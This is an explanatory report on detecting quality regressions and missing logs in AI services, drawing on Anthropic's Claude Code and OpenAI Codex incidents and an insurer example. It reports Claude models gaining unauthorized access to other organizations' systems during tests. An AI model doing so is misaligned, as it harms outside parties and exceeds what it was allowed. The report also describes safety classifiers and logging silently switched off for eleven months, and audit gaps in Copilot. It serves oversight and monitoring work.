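The first change made medium the default level of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Anthropic's internal tests before release showed that medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results on most tasks. The company told users about the new default in a dialog box. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, yet most of them kept the default. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff. It had measured the loss in quality but misjudged how much users would mind. Averages over many tasks can also hide a larger loss on the long, difficult jobs that some customers care about most.

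The second change was meant to make resuming a session cheaper after more than an hour idle. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with every turn, as a record of why it made its previous edits. The change was supposed to remove old reasoning once, but a bug removed it on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, the bug also removed the reasoning from the current turn. The model kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier actions.

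The bug should have been visible in an ordinary operational metric, the number of cache misses. Prompt caching stores text that the servers have already processed, which makes the next request cheaper. Removing reasoning from the prompt caused later requests to miss the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A chart of cache misses in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour would probably have shown a jump after March 26, even if nobody had graded any answers.

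The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

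Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks were in the one that showed the 3% drop. If it ran many evaluations, one might show a drop that size by chance, though this is less likely when two models show the same drop. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the line combined with other prompt changes, so the line might have done less harm in a different prompt. Reverting it was still sensible, because shorter answers were hardly worth the risk to coding quality.

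### What was meant to catch the faults, and what did

User reports prompted both investigations, and Anthropic credits users with helping it isolate the causes. Its own evaluations identified the prompt line, but only after complaints had led engineers to look. The company had several other safeguards:

| Safeguard | Why it missed faults |
|---|---|
| Evaluations before release | In 2025, Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the scores didn't reflect what users saw. In 2026, the set of evaluations was too narrow to show the effect of the prompt line. |
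| Code review | Reviewers approved the caching change. In a later trial, Anthropic's automatic reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. |
| Unit and end-to-end tests | The caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which few tests are likely to simulate. |
| Staff use | Many employees used a version for testing new features. A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. |

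An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers also made the caching bug harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

User reports revealed these faults, but slowly. Some users complained in early August 2025, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. In 2026, it started looking into complaints in early March and restored the old reasoning effort on April 7. Both times, it had trouble distinguishing the first reports from its usual complaints. The delay also reduced users' trust in the company. Fortune (2026) reported that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by its response.

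Automatic detection is much more advanced for speed problems than for quality problems. OpenAI's *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* describes AI agents that investigate alerts about slowdowns. In just over three months, they tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600. But the agents need an alert to start investigating, and a slightly worse answer doesn't trigger one unless something grades it.

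### Could the 2025 changes have caught the 2026 faults?

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working from broken versions of its systems, continuous quality checks in production, and better tools for tracing user complaints. It designed these mainly for faults in the servers that run the models. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and did not affect those servers or the programming interface that other companies use. Anthropic could rule out the servers immediately, perhaps partly because of the 2025 changes, although the April report doesn't mention those changes.

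A more sensitive evaluation would probably have caught the problem with the prompt line, since a broader set of evaluations did so later. It would not have settled how much reasoning effort to use, because Anthropic already knew that lower effort would slightly reduce quality and chose it for speed.

Continuous checks would have caught the caching bug only if they used the public version of Claude Code, left a session idle for over an hour and then continued it for several turns. An ordinary coding test starts a new session and works without a break, so it can run in production all day without triggering the bug. Checks on the insurer's claims assistant may miss similar bugs if policyholders often return to a conversation after lunch, so some of its probes should also pause a conversation and resume it later.

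In April 2026 Anthropic promised to have more employees use the exact public version, give its automatic reviewer more of the surrounding code, and run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual rollout for changes that might reduce intelligence. The prompt evaluations directly address a known gap. Having staff use the public version is less certain to help, because the display change hid the caching bug there too. A gradual rollout helps only if someone compares the groups with and without the change on a measure that the fault affects, which for the caching bug means looking at resumed sessions.

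### The analysis of 6,852 session files

Before Anthropic published its April report, the engineer Ben Vanik posted *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from Vanik's logs. LeadDev attributes a widely shared version on GitHub to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD. The analysis covers 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls, from January 30 to April 1, 2026.

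Its most useful measure is how many files the model read for each edit it made. This fell from 6.6 in the period up to February 12 to 2.0 between March 8 and 23. Over the same time, the share of edits to files that the model had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. An operator can compute both figures from tool logs without grading any code. They are indirect evidence, since a model might also read less because it has become more efficient, but Vanik's interruptions of the model also rose, from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls.

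Anthropic's account confirms part of this. The default effort fell in early March, and the caching bug made the model forgetful from March 26, during the last week of the logs. The prompt line can't have contributed, because Anthropic added it two weeks after the logs end. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the reported symptoms align closely with the three causes.

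The three changes match the symptoms better than they match the dates. The number of reads per edit had already fallen to about three in the second half of February, before any of the three changes. In a reply to the analysis, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team pointed to adaptive thinking, which Anthropic had introduced on February 9 and which lets the model decide how long to reason. This may explain the early decline, but the April report doesn't list it among the causes.

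Cherny rejected the claim that hiding the reasoning text had made the model worse. Cherny wrote that the setting changes only what users see, and that reasoning missing from the stored files may have misled Claude when it analyzed them. That is a good objection to conclusions drawn from missing text in March, but it doesn't explain why the estimated length of the reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, when the text was still visible in all the files.

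Several other findings are weaker than they look. Vanik ran one to three Claude Code sessions at once in February and between five and more than ten in early March, across more projects, so different work could account for some of the change in behavior. A script that blocked the model from stopping too early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but Vanik wrote it in response to the problem, so it may not have existed earlier. The analysis's claim that Anthropic rations reasoning when servers are busy rests on differences between hours of the day. One of the most striking hours has only 13 reasoning records, and adaptive thinking could also make the amount of reasoning vary. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

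### OpenAI's investigation, and what published cases leave out

OpenAI published a comparable account of its coding tool, Codex, in October 2025. Users had been complaining since around the launch of a new model in September, although neither staff use nor the main product metrics had shown a problem. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025), the company reports that it found no single large cause. It did find several small ones:

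- Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Tests on each type of hardware showed this, and an analysis of how many users kept using Codex gave some support. OpenAI removed the hardware.
- Codex summarizes a conversation when it runs out of room, and results got worse with each summary.
- A bug in how the system restricts the model's output made it switch languages in the middle of an answer. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

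The most useful step was connecting each complaint to the server that had handled the conversation. Engineers could then trace a complaint through the whole system, and they began sorting more than 100 complaints a day. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup its customers use, six months before Anthropic promised a similar change.

The investigation missed at least one fault. According to the developer johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security routine that OpenAI released on October 1, 2025 deleted settings that some programs need to find their software libraries. The programs often kept working but used much slower substitutes. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239. OpenAI had tested Codex versions from before and after the change, but the fault appeared only on certain computer setups. The routine also ran before most logging started and gave no warning.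 OpenAI fixed the fault on January 9, 2026, a day after the developer reported the cause and 100 days after the release.

Published cases over-represent companies that disclose their faults, so Anthropic's six faults are no evidence that it has more than a competitor that discloses none. Coding tools are probably over-represented too, because programmers quickly notice bad code, keep detailed logs and know how to write a bug report, while the insurer's policyholders would rarely do any of this.

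*GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) reports on a developer who audited 390,195 Codex responses and found responses whose reasoning stopped at exactly 516 tokens. This looks like a cutoff, but the cause could be in the model, the servers or Codex itself, and only OpenAI has the records to tell which.

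## Finding and measuring missing logs

OpenAI can explain the 516-token responses only if it recorded what the model, the servers and Codex each did, kept those records and can find them. The insurer likewise needs complete, retrievable records to explain each complaint about its claims assistant. It also uses its logs to calculate its failure rate, fault coverage and recovery times, so missing records can distort all three.

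### What a useful record contains

Suppose a policyholder complains in June that the assistant gave her the wrong deadline in April. To find out why, the insurer needs:

- an identifier that every part of the system attaches to its records of the request, with start and end times
- the version and route tags that it uses to compare success rates
- the question, the passages that the retrieval step found, and the answer
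- every tool call, with its arguments, its result and the length of the result before any truncation
- errors, retries, fallbacks and the reason the model stopped
- the result of every automatic check, including checks that found nothing wrong

The last item is easy to leave out. If the insurer records only the answers that a safety check blocks, a day without records could mean either that every answer passed or that the check wasn't running.

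OpenTelemetry's conventions provide standard names for many of these fields, but they are still in development and the names can change. A 2025 release, for example, renamed the field for the model's provider. If the insurer updates one component before another, the same information can be recorded under two names, and a check that looks only for the new name will count complete records as incomplete if they use the old one. The conventions also leave out the text of prompts and answers unless the operator chooses to record it. A trace of the April request can therefore follow the standard but contain neither the question nor the wrong deadline.

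### How records go missing

| What happened | Example at the insurer | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The system never recorded the event | A new phone app calls the model without the logging code | Compare with a count from outside the log, or send a probe request |
| The system dropped the record | A server crashes before sending its last records | Sequence numbers and heartbeats |
| Sampling left it out | The insurer keeps one trace in ten | Store the sampling rule and rate with each trace |
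| A field is empty | The record lacks the prompt version | Measure how often each field is filled in |
| Nothing links it to the request | The database log lacks the request identifier | Look for traces with too few spans |
| The insurer deleted it too soon | Records last 30 days, and the complaint arrives after 60 | Compare the age of the oldest record with how late complaints arrive |
| A search missed it | The record is in an archive that the search doesn't cover | Search for records known to exist |

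Sampling is deliberate, and it does little harm if the insurer takes it into account. Many operators keep every trace that contains an error message and a small share of the rest. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests end in an error message, and another 4,000 get a wrong answer that looks normal. If the insurer keeps all of the first group and 1% of everything else, it stores about 10,990 traces, and about 1,040 of them (9.5%) are failures, compared with a true failure rate of 0.5%. The insurer can correct for this by counting each trace from the 1% sample 100 times. But its estimate of the number of wrong answers depends on about 40 traces, so the 95% range runs from about 2,700 to 5,300.

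A field can appear blank even when the data still exist. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes compliance records for Microsoft's Copilot assistant in which the preview of some replies was blank. Opening the raw records with another tool showed that they contained the full replies in encoded form.

### Checks for missing records

**Reconciliation** compares the log with an independent count of the same events. The insurer can use the model provider's bill, the gateway's request counter or the number of new claims in the database. None of these matches the log exactly. A bill counts model calls, and one request can cause several. It may also leave out failed calls, and its month may start in another time zone. The insurer has to convert calls to requests before comparing the two. It should also check where the second count comes from, because a bill that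 the insurer's software calculates from the log will always match it, even if entries are missing.

Totals can match by accident because duplicate records can offset missing ones. If the log loses 50,000 of a million records and stores 20,000 others twice, it holds 970,000 entries but only 950,000 requests. The insurer should therefore count unique identifiers, and also compare the counts by route and by hour. If the new phone app sends 5,000 requests a month and logs none, completeness for the app is zero, but total completeness falls by only half a percentage point.

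**Sequence numbers** reveal dropped records without an outside count. Each running copy of a program numbers its records, so if record 4,815 follows record 4,811, three are missing. The method can't detect events that the program never tried to record, or records lost just before a crash.

**Heartbeats** are small records that a component sends at fixed intervals even when it has nothing else to report. Without them, the insurer couldn't tell whether a silent component had nothing to report or its log was broken. At one heartbeat a minute, each component should send 43,200 in 30 days. If only 43,000 arrive, the insurer has up to 200 minutes of logs to investigate. If each heartbeat also includes the latest sequence number, the insurer can detect some of the records lost before a crash.

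**Field completeness** is the share of records in which a field holds a valid value. Suppose the log contains 97% of requests. Of those records, 99% have the model version, 98% the prompt version and 95% the length of the tool result. The share with all three could be anywhere from 92% to 95%, depending on how often the same record lacks more than one field. Log completeness, the share of all requests that have a record with all three fields, is therefore between 89% and 92%.

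**Trace completeness** is the share of requests for which every expected span is present. It falls quickly as the number of spans per request grows. If each span independently has a 99% chance of reaching the log, about 92% of eight-span traces are complete, but only 61% of 50-span traces. A missing span is easy to find if its child spans were logged, because they refer to it, but no span refers to one missing from the end of a branch. To make those losses detectable, each component should record how many calls it made to others.

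**Probe requests** can test the log as well as the answers. After sending one, the insurer waits and checks that every expected record has arrived with the right fields. If the log loses 3% of requests at random, 100 probes have about a 95% chance of exposing the loss. But records often disappear in bursts or on one route, and 100 probes sent between bursts or by another route would miss the loss.

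### What missing records do to the failure rate

After converting calls to requests, the insurer finds that billing shows 1,000,000 requests for the month. The application log holds 970,000, of which 4,850 failed. The failure rate in the log is 0.5%, but nobody knows what happened to the other 30,000 requests:

- If they all succeeded, the true rate is 4,850 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.485%.
- If they all failed, it is (4,850 + 30,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = 3.485%.

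The range is three percentage points wide because 3% of the records are missing. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink as traffic grows if the same share of records is missing. The range is correct only if the billing total is right and the insurer correctly judged the requests it did log.

The error budget is 10,000 failures, so the insurer has missed its objective if more than 5,150 of the missing requests (about 17%) failed. Whether that is likely depends on why the records are missing. If a full disk stopped the log while the assistant kept working, the missing requests probably failed at the usual rate, which adds only about 150 failures. If the servers that answer customers crashed and lost their records, most of the missing requests may have failed. The insurer should check when the gaps occurred before assuming how many of the missing requests failed.

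### Estimating the total from two logs

An operator without a reliable bill can estimate the total from two incomplete logs using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. To count fish, for example, they mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

The insurer's gateway log holds 960,000 requests and its application log holds 970,000. Of these, 940,000 appear in both. The application log therefore contains 97.9% of the requests in the gateway log. If it contains the same share of all requests, the total is

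960,000 × 970,000 ÷ 940,000 ≈ 990,600

Billing shows that the estimate is about 9,400 too low. The full breakdown explains why:

| | In the application log | Not in the application log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the gateway log | 940,000 | 20,000 | 960,000 |
| Not in the gateway log | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 970,000 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two logs together contain 990,000 different requests. The formula estimates that about 640 more are missing from both, but the real number is 10,000. The formula assumes that a request missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. Here, the application log holds 97.9% of the requests that the gateway recorded but only 75% of those that it missed. A single network fault that cut off both logs for just under seven hours could account for the underestimate.

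If each log tended to miss what the other caught, the estimate would be too high. Errors in matching records also raise it. Suppose 1% of the 940,000 matches failed because one log cut off the end of the identifier. The estimate would rise to about 1,000,600, almost exactly the billing total, but only because two errors had canceled out.

The second log still narrows the range of possible failure rates, because it covers 20,000 of the 30,000 requests missing from the application log. Suppose it has enough detail to tell which of those requests failed, and 1,000 did. The insurer now has 5,850 known failures and 10,000 unknown results, so the true rate is between 0.585% and 1.585%. It still can't show that it met its 1% objective. If it had trusted the capture-recapture total, it would have calculated a range of 0.59% to 0.65% and wrongly concluded that it could.

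### Anthropic's eleven months without classifier records

An operator can lose every record of one kind while the rest of its logs look normal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its risk report of August 14, 2026.

In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, this protection did not work on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Around 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no alerts. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, but someone would have had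 to go back to them to find a harmful conversation.

Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its previous risk report in February. Neither outlet explains what led to the discovery. An outside tip in April 2026 was about a separate incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work.

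Sequence numbers and heartbeats would probably not have exposed the gap, because the log lost nothing that a component had tried to send. Reconciliation could have exposed it. The platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day on average, so a daily table of exchanges and classifier results for each platform would have shown hundreds of thousands of exchanges and no classifier results. This check works best if the classifiers record every result and not only alerts, because a day without alerts may be normal. A harmless daily test message on each platform, which the classifier is set to flag, would also have exposed the gap, because no alert would have arrived.

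Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers in order to test the model.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

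The review covered the whole period, which is far better than sampling it. Its weakest part is the red-teaming group. According to The Next Web, a footnote in the risk report acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of Anthropic's vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Such a person's conversations would look like part of the job. If all 30 transcripts in a random sample are harmless, about 35 of the 378 could still be harmful at the usual 95% confidence level. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with scanning 133 million exchanges. The published figures also don't show how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 would miss. Anthropic could measure this by adding transcripts that experts have already judged harmful and counting how many the model flags.

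thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticizes how long mistakes like this one last and how much traffic they affect. Anthropic draws a similar lesson. It believes the discovery makes other, similar gaps more likely, and it has revised its earlier risk rating.

### Gaps in Microsoft's Copilot logs

An operator should test a supplier's logs as well as its own. In August 2025 Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents, could use a file in an answer without naming the file in the audit record. Counting events would not have revealed the problem, because the record existed and only one of its fields was incomplete. Investigators need that field to find out who has seen a confidential document.

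After Microsoft fixed the logging gap, a writer at Office 365 for IT Pros had Copilot summarize a file and found the file's details in the audit record. This is good evidence that the fix works for that kind of request, but one test can't show that it works for all requests.

The other case involves Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a test by the monitoring company Datadog that works much like a probe request. The researchers created an agent, made several changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, and looked for the records. After 30 minutes they found only two types of event. Some records arrive late, so they waited 24 hours, but records of four types of change were still missing. These changes concerned sharing, authentication, publication and the agent's own logging settings.

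The fourth type is the most serious for log completeness. If nobody records a change to the logging settings, a later gap in the log looks the same as a period in which nothing happened. The insurer should keep its record of these changes in a separate system that the people who can change the settings cannot edit.

Microsoft rated the problem as important and fixed it, and Datadog confirmed in October 2025 that all four types were appearing. In November, two of the four were missing again. In March 2026, Datadog still found them inconsistent, but Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog has a commercial interest because it sells tools that use these logs, but Microsoft had reproduced the original gap.

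An operator that tested the log only once after the repair would have missed the relapse. Intermittent gaps also require repeated tests. If the system records an event half the time, a single test has a 50% chance of passing, but five tests have only about a 3% chance of all passing. A mismatch between a log and its documentation can be an error in the documentation. Datadog originally reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that it was logging that event as intended and corrected the documentation.

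### Records that a search missed

Complete records can also fail to turn up when someone needs them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error left one open. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

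In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked what period, models and types of test those transcripts covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Both questions matter because a scan can find incidents only in the records it covers.

A fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) explained in September that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, partly because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and this incident was among them. Staff came across the set in August while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator that was going to investigate the incidents.

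The discovery resembles reconciliation because someone collected the same records for another purpose, and the two collections didn't match. Anthropic could have made this comparison deliberately in July by taking a list of all test runs from the system that schedules them and checking whether the search had covered each one.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

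Finding the four known incidents is a useful test of the search, but four is a small number. A search that detects only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The test may also have been too easy, because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. The search is more likely to have missed incidents in its first stage, which excluded 98% of transcripts without Claude reviewing them. Anthropic could estimate that risk by having Claude review a random sample of the excluded transcripts.

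The result also applies only to severe incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes other unintended actions, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company considers these significantly less severe.

The insurer could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it discovers that an outdated document gave some customers the wrong deadline, and it searches its traces for that document's identifier. The search will miss traces recorded before the insurer introduced the identifier, as well as any in an archive that the search tool doesn't cover. Before the insurer tells customers or a regulator how many people the mistake affected, it should check that the search finds the complaints it already knows about and list the periods and systems searched.

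### How much to keep

The best argument for keeping every record is that operators rarely know in advance which ones they will need. No alert had marked any of the contractor conversations as important, and Anthropic could review them only because it had kept the transcripts. Deleting transcripts after 30 days would have removed about ten of the eleven months. Sampling works well for measuring common failures but is a poor way to find rare ones. A random 1% sample would probably have included at most one of the 62 conversations that staff read in full.

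For a service as small as the insurer's, cost is a weak objection to keeping full records. If each record takes up 100 kilobytes, a million requests a month take up 100 gigabytes, which would cost $200 at an assumed $2 per gigabyte for a searchable log. Logging can cost much more for agents that make many model calls, since each call may repeat the whole conversation so far. With 50 calls of 100 kilobytes each per request, the same traffic would cost $10,000 a month.

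Privacy and security are much stronger objections. People tell a claims assistant about injuries, debts and burglaries. The insurer may protect its claims database well but copy the same details into a log that dozens of engineers can search. Tool calls can also contain passwords or access keys, which makes the log valuable to an intruder. The insurer can prevent such leaks by not storing the text, but it can't undo the harm by deleting the log afterwards.

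Detailed records can also create legal work. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's point that if records show Copilot opened certain files for a user, even briefly, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files. Planning for such requests is better than avoiding keeping records, because an insurer that can't show what its assistant told a customer may also be in a weak position in court.

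These objections apply mainly to the text of conversations. Most of the checks above need only identifiers, times, versions, lengths and results. The insurer can therefore keep these for every request and treat the text more strictly. It has several ways to do so:

- **Redaction** removes names, account numbers and other personal details before storage. It is never perfect. If a million requests contain three such details each and the software catches 99%, 30,000 remain in the log. It can also remove the date or policy number that an engineer needs to reproduce a mistake.
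- **Fingerprints** are short codes calculated from a text. The insurer can use one to check whether a customer's copy of an answer is genuine without storing the answer itself. A fingerprint of something short, such as a policy number, offers little protection, because an intruder can calculate the codes for all possible numbers and compare them.
- **Separate storage** keeps the text where only a few people can read it, and records every time they do.
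- **Different retention periods** let the insurer delete most text early and keep failures, disputed claims and a random sample for longer.

Automatic monitoring without storage is a newer compromise. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that Anthropic has introduced a system for business customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Customers get much of the privacy they want, and the provider can still act on what the monitor detects. But if the monitor misses something, or a wrong setting turns it off for eleven months, nobody can run a better monitor over the deleted text. An operator that chooses this approach therefore needs particularly good evidence that the monitor is running, such as a count of checked requests for every route and daily test messages.

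The insurer could reasonably keep the basic data on every request to its claims assistant for two years and the redacted text for 90 days, unless the law requires a different period. Thirty days would be too short because the outcome of a coverage question may take weeks to emerge. The insurer would keep the text of a disputed claim until the dispute ends. Probe requests can also test this policy. A probe's text should still be there on day 89 and be gone from every copy, including backups, after the deadline.

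## Reading the three indicators together over time

Once the insurer knows how complete its logs are, it can ask whether its claims assistant is getting better or worse. Monthly figures can change because the system or its logging changed, because more people used the assistant, or by chance. Reading the three indicators together helps to tell these explanations apart.

### Turning events into rates

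Raw counts grow with use. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues found that the volume of generative AI incidents was nearly ten times higher after GPT-4's release than in the GPT-3.5 era, a rise they attribute to millions of new users. The paper gives no request counts, so an outsider can't tell whether each request had become more or less likely to encounter a problem.

The usual solution is to divide by exposure, the number of chances an event had to occur. Suppose the assistant used a fallback 4,000 times in 1.0 million requests in September and 5,700 times in 1.5 million requests in October. The count rose by 43%, but the rate fell from 0.40% to 0.38%. The insurer needs both figures, since the count determines how many fallback answers its specialists may have to check.

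The exposure should be the denominator the insurer chose for each fault, such as model calls for model faults. If a redesign makes the assistant call the model twice per request instead of once, faults per request may double even if the model is just as reliable.

The definition of the event also has to stay the same. Raising the timeout from 20 to 30 seconds reduces the number of fallbacks without making the model faster. Switching providers can have a similar effect. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that some providers of hosted models send error messages under a success code, while others send an empty reply. The insurer should therefore apply its own definition of a failed call to every provider. If it has to change the definition, it can calculate the rate under both definitions for a month or two and then start a new line on the chart.

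The chart should show the date of every change to the model, prompts, document index, timeouts, logging, sampling and graders. Changes to logging are easy to forget because customers don't notice them. The dates help rule out other explanations when an indicator moves. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* reports that timeouts fell from 2.72% to 0.47% of one customer's requests between February and March 2025, after engineers changed how the service kept connections open during long requests. Before crediting the change, the researchers checked that no other fix or expansion of capacity had overlapped with it. This makes the explanation more convincing, though the figures cover only two months and one customer, chosen as an illustration.

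### Control limits

One attendee at the NIST workshops complained to Rao and colleagues that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. A control chart shows this uncertainty, which can help readers judge whether October was really better than September. It plots the rate over time with a center line, usually the long-run average, and limits three standard deviations above and below that line. A point outside the limits suggests that something has changed.

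For a proportion p measured on n requests, the limits are

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose the fallback rate has averaged 0.40% over the past two years. For the 1.5 million requests in October, the limits are 0.385% and 0.415%. October's rate of 0.38% is just below the lower limit, so the chart appears to show a real improvement.

But the formula assumes that each request falls back independently of the others, and real faults arrive in clusters. When the main model goes down for ten minutes, every request during that time needs a fallback. Overload probably causes clusters too, since *ServeGen* (2025) found that requests to language models in production often arrive in bursts.

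Suppose all fallbacks come from outages, and each outage affects the same share of the month's traffic. If outages occur independently, about 40 times a month on average, the standard deviation of the monthly count is √40, or about 6.3, which is 16% of the average. The fallback rate varies by the same percentage.

| Assumption | Limits for September | Limits for October |
|---|---|---|
| Every fallback is independent | 0.381% to 0.419% | 0.385% to 0.415% |
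| Fallbacks come from about 40 outages a month | 0.21% to 0.59% | 0.21% to 0.59% |

October's rate is now unremarkable, since it corresponds to 38 outages instead of 40. The extra traffic doesn't narrow the second pair of limits, because each outage affects more requests. If some outages last much longer than others, the limits should be even wider.

The insurer can also chart the outages themselves. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) sets the limits for a count of independent events at the average plus or minus three times its square root, or 21 to 59 outages a month here. The insurer then needs a fixed rule for when one outage ends and the next begins.

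If the insurer can't identify the clusters, it can estimate their effect from past months. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* explains one method. For each month, the insurer uses the ordinary formula to calculate how many standard deviations the rate was from the average. It then averages the size of the month-to-month changes in that number, divides by 1.128 and multiplies the width of the limits by the result. For September, the multiplier should be about 10.

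*The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) proposes a similar method that also works for averages, such as response times. One example is a Danish clinic for children with diabetes, where average blood sugar in April 2020 was above the upper limit of an ordinary chart. The clinic saw few patients that month, the first of lockdown. Once the chart took the number of patients into account, the point was within the limits.

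According to Anhøj and colleagues, limits based on fewer than about 20 to 25 points are less reliable, and charts of this kind are slow to detect small or gradual changes. An insurer with six months of data could get enough points by plotting weekly instead of monthly values.

Wider limits can also hide a real problem. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared 41 hospitals and found several outliers using ordinary limits. After a correction for extra variation, only one hospital triggered an alert and one appeared better than expected. The correction is right if the extra variation is harmless, but some of it could come from differences in care. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* therefore recommends looking for a missing explanation and adjusting the limits only as a last resort. The insurer could start by plotting each provider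 and region separately. If one region causes most of the variation, fixing the problem there is better than widening the limits for every region.

### How missing logs can fake an improvement

No control limit can protect the insurer if the log omits failures. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 requests fail every month, and the log at first records 99.5% of both failures and successes. A software update then reduces the share of failures recorded to 60%.

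| | What happened | Logged before the update | Logged after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 9,950 | 6,000 |
| Successes | 990,000 | 985,050 | 985,050 |
| All requests | 1,000,000 | 995,000 | 991,050 |
| Log completeness | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Failure rate | 1% | 1% | 0.61% |

The apparent failure rate has fallen by almost 40%, although the assistant's actual failure rate hasn't changed. Completeness has slipped by only 0.4 percentage points, so an alert set at 99% doesn't go off. Failures are so rare that the log can lose a large share of them with little effect on completeness.

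The insurer can check whether 4,000 failures really turned into successes by dividing the logged successes by the 1,000,000 requests on the provider's bill. If they had, this share would have risen from 98.5% to about 98.9%, but it is still 98.5%. Dividing the logged failures by the billed requests doesn't help, because the result is still only 0.60%. The check on successes works only if the log still records them as well as before, so the insurer should also test the logging of failures directly. It can send 100 probe requests designed to fail and count how many appear in the log as failures. After the update, it would find about 60.

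When the insurer repairs the log, the apparent failure rate rises back from 0.61% to 1%, an increase of about 65%. Unless the chart marks the repair, someone might blame whatever software the insurer released that week.

Failures sometimes destroy their own records. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines incidents in which graphics processors at a German computing center became unreachable. The temperature, power and other readings often looked normal beforehand, and in all five incidents with complete data, some or all of the processor's readings then disappeared. The method partly guarantees this result, since the researchers dated each incident by a sharp drop in the monitoring data. But the center had identified the incidents separately, and in one case its health check detected the problem many hours after the readings had disappeared, so an alert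 for missing data would have been faster.

Missing data can also be a false alarm. *ARMOR* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing faults from incomplete data, notes that a monitoring program can run out of memory and crash while the service itself stays healthy. But it also notes that gaps in the data often coincide with real failures. The insurer should therefore investigate a gap as a possible fault without counting it as one.

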